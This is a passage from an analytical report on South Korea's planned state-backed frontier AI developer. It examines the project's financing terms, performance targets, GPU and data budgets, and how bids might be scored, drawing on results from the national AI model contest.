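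By June 2026 the National Growth Fund, a separate state-backed fund, had decided to invest in Upstage, one of the three teams left in the contest, and in the chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI. 유 (2026) noted in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* that all three build models or chips rather than consumer services. If Upstage bids, the state could be judging a company in which it already has an interest. The tender rules should make clear how the judges would handle that, and whether money from another state-backed fund could count as private matching.

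Ryu has promised fair access for start-ups with the necessary technology and people, but the financing makes that promise hard to keep just by letting everyone apply. A start-up would probably need a large company's support to make a credible bid, unless the rules gave it credit for technology or let it find investors after winning.

### Foreign money and other missing terms

Foreign investment could make the private contribution much easier to raise. A foreign chipmaker or cloud company might also bring equipment and expertise. But the government wants a model that no other country can withhold, and a foreign investor with a veto or a claim on the technology could weaken that protection. Ryu said on 2 October that the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to allow foreign investment.

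A ban on all foreign ownership could exclude firms generally regarded as Korean, because many large South Korean companies have foreign shareholders. The ministry could instead limit foreign investors' votes and board seats, or deny them access to the model's parameters and training data. Bidders need to know which investors are allowed before they approach any.

The ministry has not said whether private investors must pay their matching money in cash or could contribute data-centre space, GPUs, software or researchers' time. If these count, a large group could easily put a high value on facilities it already owns. The matching money would then look large on paper but leave the developer short of cash for salaries and electricity.

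The type of share is also undecided. Ordinary shares would let the state benefit fully from any gain but give it little protection from loss. Preferred shares could give it first claim on dividends or sale proceeds, but private investors would then carry more of the risk and might demand a lower price. The state could also accept fewer votes in return for better financial terms. That would reassure managers who fear political interference but leave the public with less control over a company it helped fund.

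### Would it be a favour to one company?

Park's main objection on 23 October was that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group. Park also feared that the search for 11 trillion won would pressure firms to pay. Earlier that day the lawmaker had gone further, wondering whether the government wanted jobs for its political allies and another "reservoir" of money, and calling the project a possible "AI Daejang-dong" (송, 2026, *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*). Park also complained that a budget of more than 4 trillion won was based on three pages of material.

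Daejang-dong is a housing development in the city of Seongnam that began while Lee Jae-myung, now the president, was mayor. The city's development corporation owned just over half of the project company, but its dividends were capped. Private investors who owned about 7% collected roughly 400 billion won. Lee has denied wrongdoing. Park offered no evidence of a similar scheme in the frontier AI project, but the comparison shows why the state's percentage is not enough to judge a deal. The state can own half of the shares and still receive only a small part of the profit if the terms give the rest to someone else.

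Bae replied that the open call and the move to equity were meant to prevent that. After more questions in the afternoon, the minister again argued that frontier AI is a strategic asset the country has to secure, as 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*, reported.

Park's word "exclusive" is partly right. No other Korean developer could expect as much public support as the lead developer, and 10,000 GPUs would help the winner attract researchers and customers from its rivals. But it would not have a monopoly over AI in South Korea, because its customers could still use American, Chinese and other Korean models. An open call makes the winner's advantage easier to justify only if the criteria are public and the firm's valuation holds up to outside scrutiny.

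The fear of pressure also has a precedent from 2015 and 2016, when large companies gave about 77 billion won to two foundations at the urging of President Park Geun-hye's office. The resulting scandal helped end her presidency. Unlike a donor, an investor receives shares that may gain value. But the science ministry also regulates telecommunications and allocates radio frequencies to mobile operators, so a company might feel unable to refuse even if no official threatened it.

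Bae's determination to succeed could make this worse. The minister told parliament that failure could seriously affect the economy and industry. Companies might think that refusing to invest would damage their relationship with the government, and investors might expect the state to rescue the developer if it ran out of money. The ministry could reduce both problems by publishing each investor's name and the price it paid, and stating in advance whether it would provide more capital. Commitments from investors who have no other business with the ministry would be the best evidence that the private money was voluntary.

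### What investors would get back

Companies have a more practical complaint. In mid-October 유 wrote that it was still unclear what they could expect from taking part. The ministry's partial answer is that investors will receive shares and the developer will have far more GPUs than the contest offered. But the shares are attractive only if the company issuing them can eventually earn money.

Suppose private investors put in 4.7 trillion won, want a return of 10% a year and plan to sell after five years. Their shares would have to be worth about 7.6 trillion won by then. With equal matching in a new company, the whole company would have to be worth about 15 trillion won, even though much of the original money had gone into ageing chips.

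The project's technical goal makes this harder. The best Chinese open-weight models are free to download, so a Korean model that was about as good would have to attract customers through service, security, knowledge of Korean, or trust. Government agencies, the armed forces and some banks might pay for those qualities, but many other companies would probably choose the cheaper model.

The state could help by becoming a customer. In reactions to the budget that 김 collected on 3 December, Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, called on the government to create early demand for AI. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted public bodies to buy commercial Korean AI services instead of developing their own chatbots, so that start-ups could build a sales record. Both were talking about the wider industry, but a purchase agreement would also give the lead developer's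 investors more certainty about its future revenue.

It would also create a conflict of interest. As an owner, the state would gain when the developer charged more, but as a customer it would want to pay less. The state might also buy the developer's model even when a smaller Korean firm had a better one. Open bidding for public contracts would protect those firms, but the lead developer could not then promise its investors a fixed amount of government business.

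Ko also asked the government to reserve GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. The switch to equity makes this harder, because any chips the lead developer buys with the state's investment will belong to the developer. To assign some of them to a university, the state would need to write that right into the investment agreement. Private investors would reasonably want a lower share price in return for giving up some of the computing capacity they were helping to buy.

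## What the winner would have to build, and with what resources

Alarm at Claude Mythos prompted the frontier AI project, but officials are not asking the lead developer to match that model. Ryu told reporters on 2 October that equalling American companies, with their enormous capital, was an unrealistic aim. According to 안, Ryu thought state investment and matching private funds could bring South Korea close to the top Chinese open models, and that a model that good would solve a great many problems.

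The difference in hardware alone supports Ryu's caution. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Memphis site in 2025, twenty times the number planned for the Korean project, though xAI's were older types. But the ministry has not used the modest version of the target consistently, and its December budget summary again described the goal as a model of the highest global class, according to 박. Ryu's version is more useful because it gives bidders something to compare the model with. It also depends on private money that nobody has yet committed.

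### A standard that rivals keep raising

Ryu called the 95% standard in the national model contest vague and said the ministry was working with experts on a concrete goal for the new project, according to 이.

The criticism is fair, because a model that scores 95% as high on a test is not necessarily 95% as capable. Suppose the leading model answers 98% of a test's questions correctly. A rival with 95% of that score would answer about 93% correctly and make more than three times as many mistakes, which may matter more than the score in a hospital or a bank.

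Replacing the percentage with "close to the best Chinese open-weight models" leaves a second difficulty, because the best models change every few months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on 3 December on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had released the model's parameters only on 4 November, a month after Ryu's briefing.

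Earlier rankings show how quickly a Korean model can fall further behind the best open-weight model. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis gave K-EXAONE, from LG AI Research, 32 points on its Intelligence Index, making it seventh among open-weight models and the best Korean one. The leader, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Zhipu, had 42. In February Zhipu's next model, GLM-5, scored 50, so K-EXAONE dropped from 76% of the best open-weight score to 64% in about a month, although its own score hadn't changed. These scores are too old to measure today's gap, since the Korean teams have been through another stage of the contest and Chinese firms have released new models.

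### Writing the target into a contract

A contract needs a standard that both sides can apply on a known date. It could fix that standard at signing, for example at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lead developer would then know exactly what it has to achieve, but that level may be ordinary by the time it delivers. Using the best rival on the delivery date would keep the comparison relevant. However, the developer cannot control what Moonshot releases a week before the test, so investors would have to back a promise whose difficulty nobody can estimate.

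The ministry could define the target in at least three ways.

| Target | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rank | Third or better among open-weight models on a named index | The public can understand it easily | It depends on when rivals release models, and it hides the size of the gap |
| A test score | At least 60 points on a fixed version of a named test | The developer knows the goal from the start | It goes out of date, and the developer can train for the test |
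| A gap in months | At most six months behind the best Chinese open-weight model | It keeps pace with the field | It needs a consistent record of past scores |

*과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수…550조 AIDC 투자 뒷받침* (박, 2026) reported that the ministry had already used a ranking as a target. Its plan for the second half of 2026, which it presented to the president on 16 July, included a Korean model at around tenth place in the world. The Korean phrase, "10위권", can mean either the top ten or somewhere near tenth. A contract would have to specify which, as well as whether several versions of one company's model take up several places and whether closed models count.

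A score avoids those disputes, but a developer that knows the test can collect similar questions and train on them, so that the score rises faster than the model's general ability. Keeping the questions secret from the developer helps, as long as an independent body runs the test.

To measure the gap in months, the judges would look up when a Chinese open-weight model first reached the Korean model's score. If the Korean model scored 60 in December 2027 and a Chinese model first did so that July, the gap would be five months. This measure fits Ryu's aim best, because the public could see how far behind the country is and the developer wouldn't be penalized for one unlucky release date. It would become less reliable if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, since the developer could then close the gap by catching up with an old one. A minimum score, fixed at signing, would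 protect the state against that.

Whichever measure the ministry chooses, it is harder to enforce with equity than with a grant. The state can withhold the next part of a grant if the developer misses its target, but it cannot easily return shares it has already bought. The investment agreement would have to specify what happens if the developer misses the target, such as the state receiving extra shares or making a smaller later payment.

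### What the state's money buys

The budget for data grows much faster from its 2026 level than the budget for chips, according to 장 (2026), *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*.

| Item | 2026 budget | 2027 budget bill | Planned purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2.08 trillion won | 3.85 trillion won | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class |
| Training data | 30 billion won | 800 billion won | About 1 trillion tokens |
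| Researcher programme | None | 25 billion won | Training for specialists in generative AI |

The GPU budget works out to 385 million won (about $285,000) per processor, which probably covers much more than the chip. Under the ministry's existing GPU programme, cloud companies use state money to buy the processors, install them and run them as a service. In July the ministry planned to extend that programme and spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubins, as 최 (2026) reported in *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*. The September bill has the same number of GPUs and nearly the same sum, so officials most likely reused the July estimate, including installation and service.

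As a rough comparison, the programme's 2026 round provides 10,000 GPUs of mixed types, including some Vera Rubins, for about 2 trillion won (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). That is about 200 million won per GPU, roughly half the new price.

The alternative to buying GPUs is renting them. The ministry has budgeted 250 billion won in 2027 for the "AI for All" chatbots, which it expects to cover renting about 2,000 B200s, Nvidia's previous generation, as 서 reported. Renting a B200 for the year would therefore cost at most 125 million won, and the price of one Vera Rubin would cover at least three years' rent. Since the newer chip trains models up to six times as fast, according to 최's July account, buying looks reasonable if the developer keeps its GPUs busy.

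Under the July plan, however, cloud companies would have held the GPUs, and the government wanted them partly for public services such as "AI for All". If the state now buys shares in the lead developer, the developer will presumably buy the GPUs itself and may have to pay a cloud company to house and run them. A bidder needs to know whether the 385 million won still includes that service, because running 10,000 GPUs for several years could use up a large part of the private money.

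The 3.85 trillion won is the ministry's whole 2027 budget line for adding GPUs, so concentrating it on one developer leaves little new capacity for other companies and universities.

### A trillion tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The tokens come from a fixed list, which usually has 100,000 entries or more. A common word may be one token, while a rare word may take four or five. During training, the model learns to predict the next token.

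The data budget comes to 0.8 won a token. At that rate, an English novel of 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, would cost about 104,000 won, several times its bookshop price. At this price the ministry could be paying for permission to train on protected works, or for new material such as worked solutions by engineers and doctors. The press accounts differ on this. 서 says the money is for building high-quality data, while Nam says it is for buying data. New expert material would cost far more than 0.8 won a token, and existing archives might cost far less, so a bidder can infer little from the average about what the ministry expects.

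A trillion tokens is also a small part of what a large model needs. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The state's data would cover about 6% of that. The lead developer would have to find the rest, mostly from websites, public code and text generated by other models. Good data can still have a large effect, because developers often train on their best data several times or save it for the last part of training.

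If the agreement sets the amount of data in tokens, it should name the tokeniser. Tokenisers designed mainly for English tend to split Korean text into more tokens, so the same Korean archive might count as 600 billion tokens with one tokeniser and a trillion with another.

### How far 10,000 GPUs would go

A rough estimate of the computing power available for training depends on the number of GPUs, the speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run.

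The chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. 최's June article puts Vera Rubin at 35 quadrillion operations a second, which matches Nvidia's figure for training with four-bit numbers, the least precise format. The speed drops to 17.5 quadrillion with eight-bit numbers and about 4 quadrillion with sixteen-bit numbers, but lower precision makes it harder to keep training stable.

No developer gets the full published speed, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported that it used 38% to 43% of the published sixteen-bit speed when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. The figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model, which it trained mainly with eight-bit numbers, work out to about 17% of the eight-bit speed.

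With eight-bit numbers, a rate of 20% and a run of 90 days, the calculation goes as follows:

1. 10,000 GPUs × 17.5 quadrillion operations a second = 1.75 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
2. At 20% of full speed, that leaves 3.5 × 10¹⁹.
3. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run performs about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 27 followed by 25 zeros.

Kimi K2 can serve as a comparison because Moonshot published its size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so its main training took about 6 × 32 billion parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares that with what the Korean GPUs could do in 90 days.

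| Number format | Speed per GPU (quadrillion a second) | Share achieved | Operations in 90 days | Compared with Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit | 4 | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | About 40 times |
| Eight-bit | 17.5 | 20% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | About 90 times |
| Four-bit | 35 | 15% | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | About 140 times |

In the eight-bit case, the project's GPUs could repeat K2's main training in about a day. The best Chinese models have improved a great deal since K2 came out in July 2025. If Kimi K3.1 Pro took ten times as much computing, which is only a guess, the same GPUs could repeat its main training in about ten days. The hardware therefore looks sufficient for Ryu's target.

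The main run is only part of the work. Developers also train many smaller models to find out which designs and mixtures of data work, and some large runs fail. After the main run they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and software rewards the attempts that succeed. This now takes a lot of computing power for models that do long tasks. Serving customers also takes GPUs. The real margin is therefore much smaller than 90 times, although it is probably still comfortable for one developer.

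The same arithmetic weakens Ryu's argument that 1,000 GPUs per company are too few to keep up with the frontier. If those GPUs are B200s, which perform about 4.5 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, a contest team could in theory repeat K2's main training in less than six weeks. The team would have little time or computing left for experiments, and K2 is no longer near the top. Still, the gap between Korean and Chinese models probably comes partly from differences in data, experience and skilled researchers, not only from a shortage of GPUs.

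### Delivery, space and power

The project cannot use the new GPUs in March 2027 unless somebody orders them before the state invests. ZDNet Korea reported that Vera Rubin systems entered full supply around September 2026 and that server makers including Dell, HPE and Supermicro are competing to sell them. But a Korean buyer has to compete with much larger customers for the chips. Press reports of the September budget and the October briefing gave no delivery date for the 10,000 GPUs.

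Until the Vera Rubins arrive, the ministry planned to start with 7,000 GPUs it already had and then add 8,000 rented from private operators, according to 장. It described this plan on 1 September, before it separated the project from the contest, so bidders cannot assume the offer still stands. If it does, the first 7,000 GPUs could be enough for serious work in March. If they are all B200s in one linked cluster, they could repeat K2's main training in under a week. If they are spread over several data centres, they would be useful mainly for experiments.

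Data centre space may be harder to find than GPUs. In July an industry source told 최 that data centres had too little room to take a large new shipment by 2027, and the article said it was uncertain whether there would be space to run all 10,000 GPUs at once. Nvidia's main Vera Rubin system puts 72 GPUs in a cabinet that uses roughly 200 kilowatts, while a cabinet in an older data centre may be designed for 10 kilowatts. The system also needs liquid cooling, so the operator of an older data centre would have to install pipes, pumps and heavier power lines before the GPUs arrived.

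The project would need about 139 of these cabinets, which would draw about 28 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment might raise the total to 35 megawatts. At about 180 won per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost roughly 55 billion won, which is small compared with the 3.85 trillion won for the GPUs. Getting a grid connection of that size in time is harder than paying for the electricity. Ko Byoung-chul, whose reaction to the budget was among those 김 collected, urged the government to secure power lines and water for data centres along with the chips.

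The government's largest measure to add data centre capacity will come too late for the first training run. SK, GS and Naver plan data centres of a gigawatt or more, but these will open in stages from 2029, according to 박's July report. A special law meant to speed up such projects takes effect in March 2027, when the frontier work is due to start. The state's own National AI Computing Centre has been under construction since the summer of 2026 and is due to open in 2028. For 2027 the lead developer will have to use a building that is already finished or nearly so, which favours bidders that have suitable space or a partner that does.

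These delays also affect the performance target. If the state pays for its shares at the end of March 2027 and the GPUs are running six months later, a 90-day training run would end around the new year. Reinforcement learning and safety tests would then push the release into the spring of 2028, when Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about a year and a half old.

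## How the bids may be scored

The science ministry had published no selection criteria for the frontier AI project by early December 2026. Ryu Je-myung and Choi Dong-won described some principles on 2 October. The national model contest is the closest precedent for how the ministry might turn those principles into scores.

### What officials have said so far

Ryu has promised fair access for start-ups and for firms outside the contest. Choi emphasized using such a large sum as effectively as possible and said that taking part in the contest would not be enough to win, 안 reported. The ministry also plans to consider the contest's third-stage results, according to 이.

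Officials have not decided whether the contest's finalists should get an advantage. Ryu thinks the ministry owes them some consideration, because they joined the contest with certain expectations and trusted the policy. But Ryu told ZDNet Korea that any incentive would have to be fair to an outside firm with better technology.

The judges will find it hard to use the contest's results and still treat outsiders equally. Outsiders have no results, so they would lose any marks given for doing well in the contest, however good their models are. The ministry could avoid this by running the same tests on every bidder's latest model. A company set up for the project would have no model yet, so the judges would have to test one from its founders.

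"Effective use" also needs a definition. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru said the government should judge its AI spending by how many companies grow and how much value they create, not by the amount spent. A bidder following that standard would focus on customers and products, while one following Ryu's technical aim would focus on the training run. Until the ministry publishes its scoring weights, bidders have to guess which it prefers.

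### The rule on original development

The contest's first stage ended on 15 January 2026, when the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI scored lowest. Naver Cloud scored high enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model did not meet the requirement of original development.

The dispute was about the vision encoder that let Naver Cloud's model interpret images as well as text. A vision encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model can process. Naver Cloud took the encoder from Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept the parameters Alibaba had trained. Naver Cloud argued that it had built the core of its model itself and that using a proven outside encoder was a normal engineering choice.

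The ministry accepted that developers everywhere use open-source code and published designs, but it required each team at least to start with untrained parameters and train them itself. That explains why two other teams survived similar accusations. The head of a rival start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records to outsiders, and the accuser apologised for not checking carefully enough. Critics pointed out that SK Telecom's model resembled DeepSeek's in design, but SK Telecom had trained its own parameters.

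The condition is reasonably clear, but the ministry spelled it out only after the teams had built their models. The original call had ruled out models made by adapting a foreign one, which left room to argue about whether a model could include a single foreign part.

The ministry has not said whether the frontier AI project will have the same originality rule, which could matter more than any scoring weight. Without one, the lead developer could download one of the Chinese models that Ryu wants to come close to, train it a little further and meet the target almost immediately. A strict rule would require the developer to pay for the whole training run and perhaps rebuild components that are available for free.

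A rule about parameters also fails to cover distillation, in which a developer starts with untrained parameters and trains them on millions of answers written by a foreign model. The new model may pick up much of the foreign model's ability, and some of its faults, without containing any of its parameters. Bidders need to know whether the ministry would count such a model as original, because that affects how much training data they have to buy or create.

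The ministry will score the bids before the frontier model exists, so the judges can only assess a promise to develop it independently. Proof has to come later, and the investment agreement could require the developer to keep its training records and save copies of the model at regular intervals so that inspectors could check where the parameters came from.

### The marks of August 2026

The contest's second stage was scored out of 100. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, were worth 40 marks, with 25 for the Artificial Analysis index and 15 for a test by the National Information Society Agency, a state body. A panel of experts gave up to 35 marks and users up to 25. The ministry published every team's marks on 27 August (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

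| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 28.8 | 17.6 | 68.8 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Motif was eliminated even though it had the best benchmark marks. Ryu said its model had done worse on usability and usefulness, which carried considerable weight, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. The ministry had raised usability from 10 to 15 of the expert panel's 35 marks. With the 25 marks from users, usability was worth 40, as much as the benchmarks. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said the teams had agreed to this beforehand, as reported by 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식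 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*.

The user marks came from two groups. 49 people who use AI professionally gave up to 15 marks, and members of the public gave up to 10. The ministry drew 200 members of the public at random from about 1,400 applicants, but only 185 remained after it removed some for conflicts of interest and others didn't submit their answers. The ministry also screened out attempts to give one company all the top or bottom marks, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

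Ryu said that the public's marks had not changed who was eliminated, and that it was hard to call any part of the evaluation decisive. The published marks support the first statement, since Motif would still have come last without the public panel. It would also have come last, by about 0.3 marks, without the professional users. But the user evaluation as a whole did decide the result, because without either group Motif would have come second with 51.7 marks and LG AI Research last with 50.1.

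The table also shows that a part's official weight can be a poor guide to its influence. The experts controlled 35 marks but rated the teams so similarly that only 2.4 marks separated the best from the worst. The users controlled 25 marks and separated the teams by twice as much. A bidder for the frontier AI project should therefore consider how widely judges are likely to spread their marks, as well as how many they can give.

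### How a conversion rule can choose the winner

Motif objected to how the ministry converted scores on the Artificial Analysis index into marks. Its model scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. After the conversion, its lead over LG AI Research shrank from 16 points to about 4. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the conversion in the ZDNet Korea column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), arguing that it was right to compress the gap because nobody knows exactly what a gap on the index means in practice.

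The ministry seems to have simply divided each index score by four, rather than making a deliberate correction, because the index is out of 100 and that part of the scoring was worth 25 marks. A quarter of Motif's exact score, 47.4, is 11.85, and Motif received 11.9. Since none of the four models reached 50 on the index, none could earn half of the 25 marks.

Another common method gives the best bidder full marks and the others marks in proportion to their scores. Under this method, Motif would have received 25 marks for the index and LG AI Research about 16.4. With the same tests, official weights and other marks, Motif's total would have been 78.9 and LG AI Research's about 77.6, so LG AI Research would have been eliminated instead.

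This doesn't prove that Motif deserved to stay, because giving the best bidder full marks would exaggerate small differences between the models. But the notice for the frontier AI project should give the conversion formula as well as the weights. Otherwise officials could choose the formula after seeing the scores, or bidders could suspect them of doing so.

### Did the teams train for the test?

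Before the results came out, the contest faced a dispute over "benchmaxing", or training a model for a particular test. It began with a claim that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached the teams around the time of July's ICML machine-learning conference in South Korea and offered data and methods that could raise scores on specific benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*.

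Lee Seung-hyun wrote that Motif had bought data related to the Artificial Analysis index. Motif denied any separate training to raise its score, and nobody has established that it cheated. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to examine the matter, and the company replied that it had found nothing to prove systematic memorisation or overfitting, in which a model learns the test material too closely to do as well on new questions. The ministry therefore did not change the marks.

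That finding rules out an obvious form of cheating, but not every way of preparing a model for the test. As an industry source told 서, Artificial Analysis receives only a model's answers, which cannot show what data the developer used. A model can also score higher after practising on similar questions, without memorising any of the real ones.

Motif's marks on the state agency's test are weak evidence about whether it trained its model for the Artificial Analysis index. Motif came first on the index, which tests only English text, and last on the agency's test, which covers Korean, as one would expect if it had trained for the index. But only 0.7 marks separated Motif from SK Telecom, which came first on the agency's test, and a small company's model could easily be slightly weaker in Korean for other reasons.

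Some of the surviving teams want benchmarks to count for less in the third stage. One team's representative argued that developers can raise even a fairly small model's score by focusing on a particular test. That is true, but all three surviving teams scored lower than Motif on benchmarks, so they also stand to gain from the change. Likely bidders who advise on the frontier AI project's criteria will also have a stake in what they recommend.

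### Rules for the third stage

The ministry was still negotiating the third-stage rules in early November. According to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, it was discussing a user test that would hide the names of the companies and their models. In August, the users knew whose model they were scoring. Motif and some other teams feared that users had favored famous brands, though nobody has measured whether this happened.

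The ministry doubted that hiding the names would work, because users can often identify a model by asking it questions. Some teams wanted the change anyway, and an industry source told 김 that the talks were moving toward it. Hiding the names would at least stop users from forming an opinion before reading an answer. The ministry could also tell users not to ask about a model's identity, and discard the scores of those who did.

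Bae Kyung-hoon questioned in August whether an evaluation designed a year and a half earlier still suited a technology that changes every three to six months. The ministry's answer is to use a "moving target", adjusting the criteria with the teams as AI develops. Ryu plans to have each team confirm in writing that it understands the final rules. This is workable in a contest, where the same teams return every few months. But changing the criteria of a tender after bidders have raised money and chosen partners could favour one of them, so the ministry would have to fix the criteria before bids open.

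Experts interviewed in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) recommended more specific measures of usability. Lee Seung-hyun suggested response times, the cost of running the model, how well it works with other software, and results from trials in industry and public services. Park Seung-hee, vice president of Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that users may be judging the screen and tools around a model rather than the model. Park wanted the ministry to record exactly which version and system it tested, so that others could repeat the test.

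A tender could apply most of these ideas to the models bidders already have. It cannot hide the bidders' names throughout, because the judges have to know who is investing and who will run the company. But one panel could test the models without knowing whose they were, while another examined the business plans.

### What a three-point bonus would do

Two hypothetical bids compete under the August weights. A contest finalist leads bid A, and a company from outside the contest leads bid B.

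| | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total | Total with a three-point finalist bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 23.0 | 29.0 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| Bid B | 26.0 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Bid B wins by two points if neither bid gets a bonus, but loses by one if its rival gets the three-point bonus. On a 100-point scale, that bonus changes the result whenever the bidder without it leads by less than three points. In August, only 1.6 points separated the three surviving teams. If Upstage and LG AI Research had each received three extra points, SK Telecom would have dropped from first place to third.

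The three-mark bonus would also be large in technical terms. Under the August conversion, three marks equal 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which is the gap between Motif and SK Telecom. If an outsider's model scored 12 points higher than a finalist's, the finalist's bonus could cancel that advantage.

The case for a bonus is that the finalists put money and staff into a contest the ministry presented as the route to a national model, and the ministry then announced a far larger programme before the contest was over. If companies learn that the government may reduce a prize's value while they compete for it, they will be more reluctant to enter the next competition.

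The ministry has promised to support the finalists until the end of 2027, so it can keep its original bargain with them without giving them a bonus in the tender. A finalist's contest model will already help it when the judges assess technical ability, so a bonus would reward the same achievement twice. If the ministry still wants to recognise the finalists, it could use their status only to break a tie, for example when two totals are within half a point of each other.

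Consortia make the bonus harder to design. If any bid that included a finalist received it, a large group could give a finalist a minor role just to collect the points. Only two companies could bring those points to a bid, so both could demand a high price for joining. Limiting the bonus to bids led by a finalist would prevent this, but it would also discourage finalists from joining a stronger partner's bid, even when that would produce the best team.

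### What an investor has to judge

Choosing a weak team in the contest was a fairly cheap mistake. Choi estimated in August that renting GPUs for one team for six months cost about 40 billion won, and the ministry could drop a weak team at the next stage. The state's investment in the lead developer is more than a hundred times that sum and much harder to withdraw.

The contest's scores also measured finished models, not whether a company could raise trillions of won or keep its partners together. The tender will need criteria for both, and the table lists some likely ones, inferred from what the project requires.

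| Criterion | Evidence the judges could ask for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Private capital | Signed commitments, including any conditions | Marks for every extra won would favour large groups |
| Governance | A draft agreement on board seats, vetoes and who appoints the technical head | Partners can sign good rules and still quarrel |
| Staffing | Named researchers, the share of their time and their employers' consent | The same people could appear in several bids |
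| Delivery | A data centre contract, GPU delivery dates and records of earlier training runs | No Korean bidder is likely to have trained a model on 10,000 GPUs |
| Return on the state's money | The price of the shares, a sales plan and commitments from customers | Bidders can easily inflate forecasts for several years ahead |

In the contest, the judges added the marks for these criteria together, so a team could make up for weakness in one with strength in another. That is risky when the developer needs all of them. Suppose technical quality is worth 60 points, and capital, governance, staffing, delivery and return are worth 40 together. A bid with 54 technical points and 8 others would beat a bid with 36 and 25, by 62 points to 61. But the winner would have only a fifth of the marks available outside technical quality, and might never be able to start.

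A minimum mark for each criterion would prevent that result. For capital, the ministry could even make the criterion pass or fail, with no extra marks for money beyond the required amount. A start-up that had found enough investors would then compete with a large group on its technology and staff. The ministry could also accept investment commitments that take effect only if the bid wins, since few investors will put money into a start-up before they know whether it will get state funding.

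A pass-or-fail test for capital would partly address a wider complaint about AI spending. Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, said in December that the government should correct any neglect of smaller firms caused by lopsided funding. The test would stop the judges from counting a large group's wealth several times over, though it couldn't remove the group's advantages in data centres and customers.

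The Korea Development Bank will examine the finances separately, so the ministry also has to decide how much of the financial review its judges should do. If both assess the sales plan, the judges could choose a winner based on forecasts that the bank later rejects. It would be cleaner for the bank to decide first which plans are financially sound and for the judges to compare only those bids, although the bank would then have to review several bids.

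### Where the scoring could fail

The wrong bidder could win if it tuned its model to the tests or if a bonus decided the outcome. Even if the ministry picked the right bidder, conflicts of interest or secret scores would give the losers good reason to distrust the result.

| Failure | Sign of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bidder trains for the tests | Its score falls sharply on new questions of similar difficulty | Test every model on unseen questions and make bidders list the training data they bought |
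| Judges have a conflict of interest | A judge has worked with a bidder or has already ruled on it | Exclude judges with business ties and publish the panel's names after the decision |
| Marks stay secret | The ministry announces only the winner | Promise in the notice to publish all marks by a fixed date |
| The bonus decides the result | The winner's lead is smaller than its bonus | Publish the totals with and without the bonus, or use it only for ties |

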